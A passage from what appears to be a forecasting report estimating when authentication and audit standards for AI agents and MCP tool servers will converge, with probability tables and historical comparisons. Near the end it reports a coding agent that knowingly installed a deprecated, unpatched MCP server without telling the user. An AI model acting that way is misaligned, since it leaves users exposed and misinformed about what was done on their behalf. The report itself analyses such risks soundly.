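Liability has a weaker record of speeding up convergence. Merchants who stood to lose money from fraud still couldn't make shoppers install SET, so losses seem to help only when the party that bears them can also make the change. Public security failures also have a limited effect. The POODLE attack led to a quick ban on SSL 3.0, but WEP stayed on old equipment long after researchers broke it.

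Seven cases are too few to separate these causes statistically, but they support the earlier expectation that logins for tools will spread faster than delegation between companies.

### The arithmetic for tool logins

The worked example is whether OAuth will reach majority use in the connection layer, meaning use by more than half of the public MCP servers found with the method of Zhou and colleagues. In their May 2026 study, the share was 30.45%.

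Five of the seven standards reached majority use, so *p*, the chance that it ever happens, starts at about 0.7. Taking the middle of each range, those five needed 2, 3, 6, 7 and 22 years, with a median of six. The formula also needs a curve for *F*, the share of eventual successes that arrive by year *t*. A simple one is

*F*(*t*) = *t*² / (*t*² + *m*²)

where *m* is the median. It starts slowly, reaches one half at the median and has a long tail. Five cases are too few to confirm that shape, and two of the five were quicker than it would lead one to expect.

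Some of the time has already gone. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, dates the first MCP specification to 5 November 2024. In whole years, MCP is now two years old, and it will be three at the end of 2027, six at the end of 2030 and eleven at the end of 2035. With a median of six:

- *F*(2) = 4/40 = 0.10
- *F*(3) = 9/45 = 0.20
- *F*(6) = 36/72 = 0.50
- *F*(11) = 121/157 = 0.77

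MCP did not reach the threshold in its first two years, so the calculation has to remove the chance that it would have done so by now. For the end of 2030:

*p* × (*F*(6) − *F*(2)) / (1 − *p* × *F*(2)) = 0.7 × 0.40 / 0.93 = 30%

The same steps give 8% for the end of 2027 and 50% for the end of 2035.

Raising *p* from 0.7 to 0.9 lifts the 2030 figure to 40%, and so does shortening the median from six years to four. For 2035, the higher *p* gives 66% and the shorter median gives 56%, so whether the market ever converges matters more over longer horizons.

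### Estimates for every layer

All the probabilities in this forecast are original estimates, based on judgement as well as arithmetic. The table uses whole numbers so that readers can check the sums, but differences of two or three percentage points are not meaningful.

The ages of the delegation, run-time and audit layers are counted from March 2026, when the first draft of AIMS, the IETF's model for agent identity, appeared. The layers are therefore about one year old now and will be two, five and ten years old at the three dates. In the last column, the low figure uses a *p* that is 30% lower and a median that is 50% longer, while the high figure uses a *p* that is 30% higher and a median that is a third shorter.

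| Layer and threshold | *p* | Median (years) | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 | Range for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection: published | | | 40% | 90% | 95% | 80–95% |
| Connection: majority use | 0.70 | 6 | 8% | 30% | 50% | 13–55% |
| Connection: weak options refused | 0.40 | 10 | 2% | 9% | 21% | 3–20% |
| Delegation: published | | | 1% | 35% | 55% | 10–45% |
| Delegation: majority use | 0.40 | 12 | 1% | 6% | 16% | 2–14% |
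| Delegation: weak options refused | 0.15 | 15 | Under 1% | 1% | 5% | Up to 4% |
| Run-time checks: published | 0.45 | 5 | 5% | 21% | 35% | 9–37% |
| Run-time checks: majority use | 0.30 | 10 | 1% | 6% | 15% | 2–13% |
| Run-time checks: weak options refused | 0.25 | 12 | 1% | 4% | 10% | 1–9% |
| Audit: published | 0.65 | 5 | 7% | 31% | 51% | 13–55% |
| Audit: majority use | 0.65 | 7 | 4% | 21% | 43% | 8–43% |
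| Audit: weak options refused | 0.30 | 10 | 1% | 6% | 15% | 2–13% |

**Connection.** The main vendors already accept one MCP specification, so the table uses a stricter test for publication: OAuth 2.1 must become an RFC. The IETF's timetable is a better guide to that than the formula. The text is nearly finished, but the working group has been slow, and another year's delay would cut the 2027 probability to about 10%. The refusal test is that the three most-used agent products block payment tools that lack a standard login by default. Only two of the seven standards ever reached default refusal, and one of those only on new equipment. The forecast sets *p* at 0.4 to account for the small number of companies that would have to agree.

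Delegation passes the publication test when the IETF finishes a standard for tokens that identify the user and every agent in the chain. The chance that a working group adopts such a draft by the end of 2027 is perhaps 70%. About 60% of the drafts in Simcoe's study ended in publication. If three-quarters of published drafts are finished by 2030, an adopted draft has a 45% chance of becoming a standard by then. Without adoption by the end of 2027, the chance is nearer 10%. The overall chance of a standard by 2030 is therefore about 35%.

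Majority use here means that most agent requests between companies carry a token of this kind. The 12-year median allows about six years for a standard and six more for companies to adopt it. The probability *p* is low because the case resembles encrypted email. Companies are even less likely to refuse requests without such tokens, because a company that did so would at first lose most of its partners.

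**Run-time checks.** Publication means that three of the five largest agent vendors support the same format for permission rules. Olivier's post for the OpenID Foundation describes a candidate, a profile of AuthZEN, which is a specification for requesting decisions from a separate policy service. Before a tool runs, the gateway or MCP server checks with that service whether this agent, acting for this user, may call the tool with these inputs. But AIMS leaves the format of permission rules open, and each vendor's own format works well enough inside its product, so vendors face little pressure to agree on one.

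The majority test requires most business users of agents to apply rules in a shared format. Its probability is lower because habits and competition both favour fewer interruptions. The refusal test requires the vendors of the five largest products to remove every mode that skips all checks. Each vendor could do this in one update, but the users who rely on those modes would object.

The *p* for **audit** should be fairly high because a company can improve its own records without a partner's help, and auditors, courts and insurers all want roughly the same facts. AIMS already lists what a record should contain, though the main vendors would still have to agree on a format. The majority test is met when most companies in a named annual survey can trace each agent action to a person and a specific agent, with or without a common format. That is some years away because many companies still run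 agents on shared keys. Refusal, where most large companies turn away outside agents whose actions nobody can trace, is unlikely before tracing is normal.

Payments need a separate estimate because six card networks can write rules for most of the market. The chance that at least four of them accept one published format for recording the user's consent is about 10% by the end of 2027, 45% by 2030 and 65% by 2035. These estimates would be higher if each network didn't want to keep its own scheme.

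The dated questions posed at the beginning now have answers too:

| Question | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% of public MCP servers require OAuth | End of 2028 | 3% |
| The three most-used agent products block payment tools without a standard login | End of 2028 | 4% |
| The IETF publishes a standard for tokens that list the whole chain | End of 2028 | 3% |
| Three of the five largest vendors share a format for permission rules | End of 2029 | 16% |
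| Most surveyed companies can trace each agent action | End of 2029 | 15% |

### Will optional login still be common in 2030?

MCP's rules make authorization optional, and this is the weak default most likely to last. Here, "common" means that at least 20% of public MCP servers, found by the method of Zhou and colleagues, let anyone use their tools. The probability that this will still be true at the end of 2030 is about 70%. It would be 85% with a threshold of 10%, and 45% with a threshold of 30%.

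The share was 40.55% in the May study, so it would have to fall by half in less than five years to drop below the threshold. Later counts vary too much to show a trend. *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (Aleinikov, 2026) reports that 53% of 8,774 remote servers have no authentication. But *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 MCP servers, found that only about one in nine scanned servers exposed anything without a login. It traces most of the serious weaknesses to defaults that leave access open.

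Many MCP servers disappear within days, so new defaults could spread through them faster than new routers spread through homes. But *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) examined 33,319 GitHub repositories and found that their growth peaked in March 2026, four months before the current login rules came out. If fewer new projects start, older code will make up more of what is running. Some open servers have nothing to protect, so the share of open servers will not fall to zero.

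### Other forecasts and official dates

The closest published forecast is *Identity Before Capability* (2026), by the foresight firm Shaping Tomorrow. The firm expects standards and guides to mature into working reference versions in 2026–27, and large buyers to start requiring proof of agent identity in 2027–28. By 2028–30, it expects the identity layer to determine which agents can do business with whom. It says competing standards would delay this by 12 to 18 months but not change the outcome.

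That last claim amounts to setting *p* at 1. Shaping Tomorrow argues that European regulators and financial supervisors will need a standard to cite by 2027–28, and that companies want to buy identity software once, not three times. Both are good reasons to expect better audit records and employee logins. They are much weaker reasons to expect a common standard for delegation between companies, because a regulator can demand traceable actions without choosing a token format. Encrypted email has had standards for decades and still isn't widely used. The table gives majority use by 2030 a 21% chance for audit and 6% for delegation, far lower than the firm's timetable implies.

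One of the firm's early indicators is a draft NIST practice guide by the end of 2026. NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) on 27 October, but its cybersecurity centre was still asking for comments on the practice guide in November. The draft will probably miss the date. If no guide is out by the end of March 2027, the firm would count that as evidence against its forecast.

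The official dates mostly cover work that is nearly done. A draft charter for the OAuth group, IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)* (2026), gives a December 2026 deadline for both OAuth 2.1 and transaction tokens. It also lists authorization for agents that act across several organizations, but without a date. The 35% probability of a published delegation standard by 2030 is therefore not based on an official deadline.

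Overlap between standards bodies is less of a worry than one might think from the number of groups. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) compared AI work at the IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, and found less direct duplication than one might expect.

### How far to trust seven cases

The sample is tiny and hand-picked, and three of the seven rows are parts of TLS. Counting TLS once leaves three successes in five, which lowers *p* to 0.6 and the 2030 figure for tool logins from 30% to 26%. Leaving out SET instead raises *p* to 0.83 and the figure to 36%. The median is about as sensitive to the choice of cases, falling to four and a half years without HTTPS and rising to six and a half without SSL.

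These changes are smaller than the ranges in the table, and they don't address a more serious bias. People write histories of standards that succeeded or failed famously, not of the hundreds that faded quietly. That is a reason to suspect the true *p* is lower, particularly for delegation, which has no established standard to build on.

### Finished parts and powerful vendors

Permission standards for agents may converge faster than the older cases did because OAuth already provides much of what they need. NIST urges developers to build on existing identity standards because many of the problems are decades old. MCP's maintainers added an OAuth framework within five months of launch, which they could hardly have done from scratch.

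For logins, this argument supports a median nearer four years than six, or about a 40% chance by 2030. The table keeps the median at six years because fewer than a third of servers used OAuth more than a year after it entered the specification. The finished parts also help less when authority passes through more services. Of the 119 OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 connected users to another service, with a separate approval for that step. OAuth can protect each step without showing the last service how the chain began.

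A handful of AI companies could also force the change, as the browser makers did. Hosting looks concentrated too. Sohail measured it with a standard index of market concentration, the sum of each network's squared share of the servers, and got 0.736. Anything above 0.25 counts as highly concentrated. But the result mostly reflects Cloudflare, which doesn't set the login rules for many of the servers behind it.

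Agent makers have more direct power, since they can decide which servers their products connect to. But browser makers waited until the old TLS versions were almost unused before refusing them, and around 40% of MCP servers are still open. Even if *p* for refusal doubled to 0.8, the chance by 2030 would be only 19%, because the wait is long. Large customers may move sooner. Dhamsania reports that Microsoft and the US National Security Agency recommend checking identity and permissions in a layer that sits in front of all of a company's servers, which protects the company without changing the servers.

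### Does AI-written code speed up migration?

There is evidence that coding agents could shorten the wait by upgrading old servers, and also that they could lengthen it by producing unsafe servers faster than anyone repairs them.

*Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two campaigns to modernize the company's software. Language models helped produce 2,333 proposed changes. At least two months later, the teams that owned the code had accepted 729 of them, which the company estimates saved well over a thousand person-days. Most of the others had received no decision. Writing the changes had become the easy part, and the delay came from reviewing, testing and deploying them.

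In one campaign, teams accepted 34.2% of the changes to a uniform C++ build system, where the software could compile and test each change before anyone saw it. In the other, they accepted only 10.5% of the changes to varied Python packages, where a mistake might not appear until the program ran in production.

Adding a login to a tool server falls between the two. It's easy to test that the server rejects callers without a token, but harder to test that every customer's agent will still connect. Google had better results with close supervision. According to *SDAD* (2026), three developers there landed 595 changes across 39 migrations in about half the usual time. But both companies assigned engineers to the job, and a forgotten MCP server has nobody to review the change.

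New code can also be insecure. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Iha et al., 2026) cites an audit of 200 applications built mainly by instructing an AI model. More than 90% had at least one vulnerability, and faulty access control was the largest category. *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five coding assistants on building a login system. When given a plain request or a general request for security, they left out key protections such as limits on password guessing. Supplying NIST's guidelines helped, and having the assistant check its own code against them helped more. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested and may do better, but the result still suggests that the instructions built into a coding product could greatly affect how secure its code is.

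Coding agents can also keep old software in use. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports on a security company's review of coding sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated MCP server. In 98% of these sessions, the agent seems to have taken the server's name from its model's training data. In one, the agent looked up the package, read that it was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user. The researchers looked only at sessions with a deprecated server, so the 98% doesn't show how often agents install or suggest one. But developers have downloaded these packages more than 17.3 million times since July 2025, two months after the maintainers archived them.

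The older cases lacked this form of lock-in. The old package keeps coming back because its name is in the training data, even though the developer never chose it and has no habit or investment to protect. Makers of coding products could block deprecated servers in an update, although a researcher told Zorz that this would work only if every maker did it.

AI coding doesn't yet justify changing the six-year median. It makes upgrades easier for companies that already want them, but it also makes it easier for everyone else to build servers carelessly. The carelessly built servers probably matter more in a count of public servers, and the upgrades probably matter more in a count of what large companies use.

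### Five observations that would change the forecast

Each row below gives the chance of an observation and the 2030 estimate with and without it. The two estimates, weighted by the chance of each case, average to roughly the original estimate. In the third row, 70% of 45 plus 30% of 10 is 34.5, or about 35%.

| Observation | Chance of seeing it | Estimate for 2030 | If it happens | If it doesn't |
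|---|---|---|---|---|
| A repeat of the scan by Zhou and colleagues finds OAuth on at least 45% of servers by the end of 2027 | 15% | OAuth on most public MCP servers: 30% | 65% | 24% |
| Two of the three most-used agent products set a date by the end of 2028 for blocking payment tools without a standard login | 15% | All three block them: 9% | 40% | 4% |
| An IETF working group adopts a draft for tokens that list the whole chain by the end of 2027 | 70% | Published delegation standard: 35% | 45% | 10% |
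| Two of the five largest vendors support the same format for permission rules by the end of 2028 | 25% | Three of the five support it: 21% | 60% | 8% |
| Visa or Mastercard shifts liability away from merchants that hold a standard record of consent by the end of 2028 | 20% | Shared format for payment consent: 45% | 80% | 36% |

The blocking date would also lower the chance that optional login is still common in 2030, from 70% to about 55%. The drop is fairly small because the rule would cover only payment tools, which make up a tiny share of public servers. If the dates covered every tool that handles private data, the estimate would fall to 40%.
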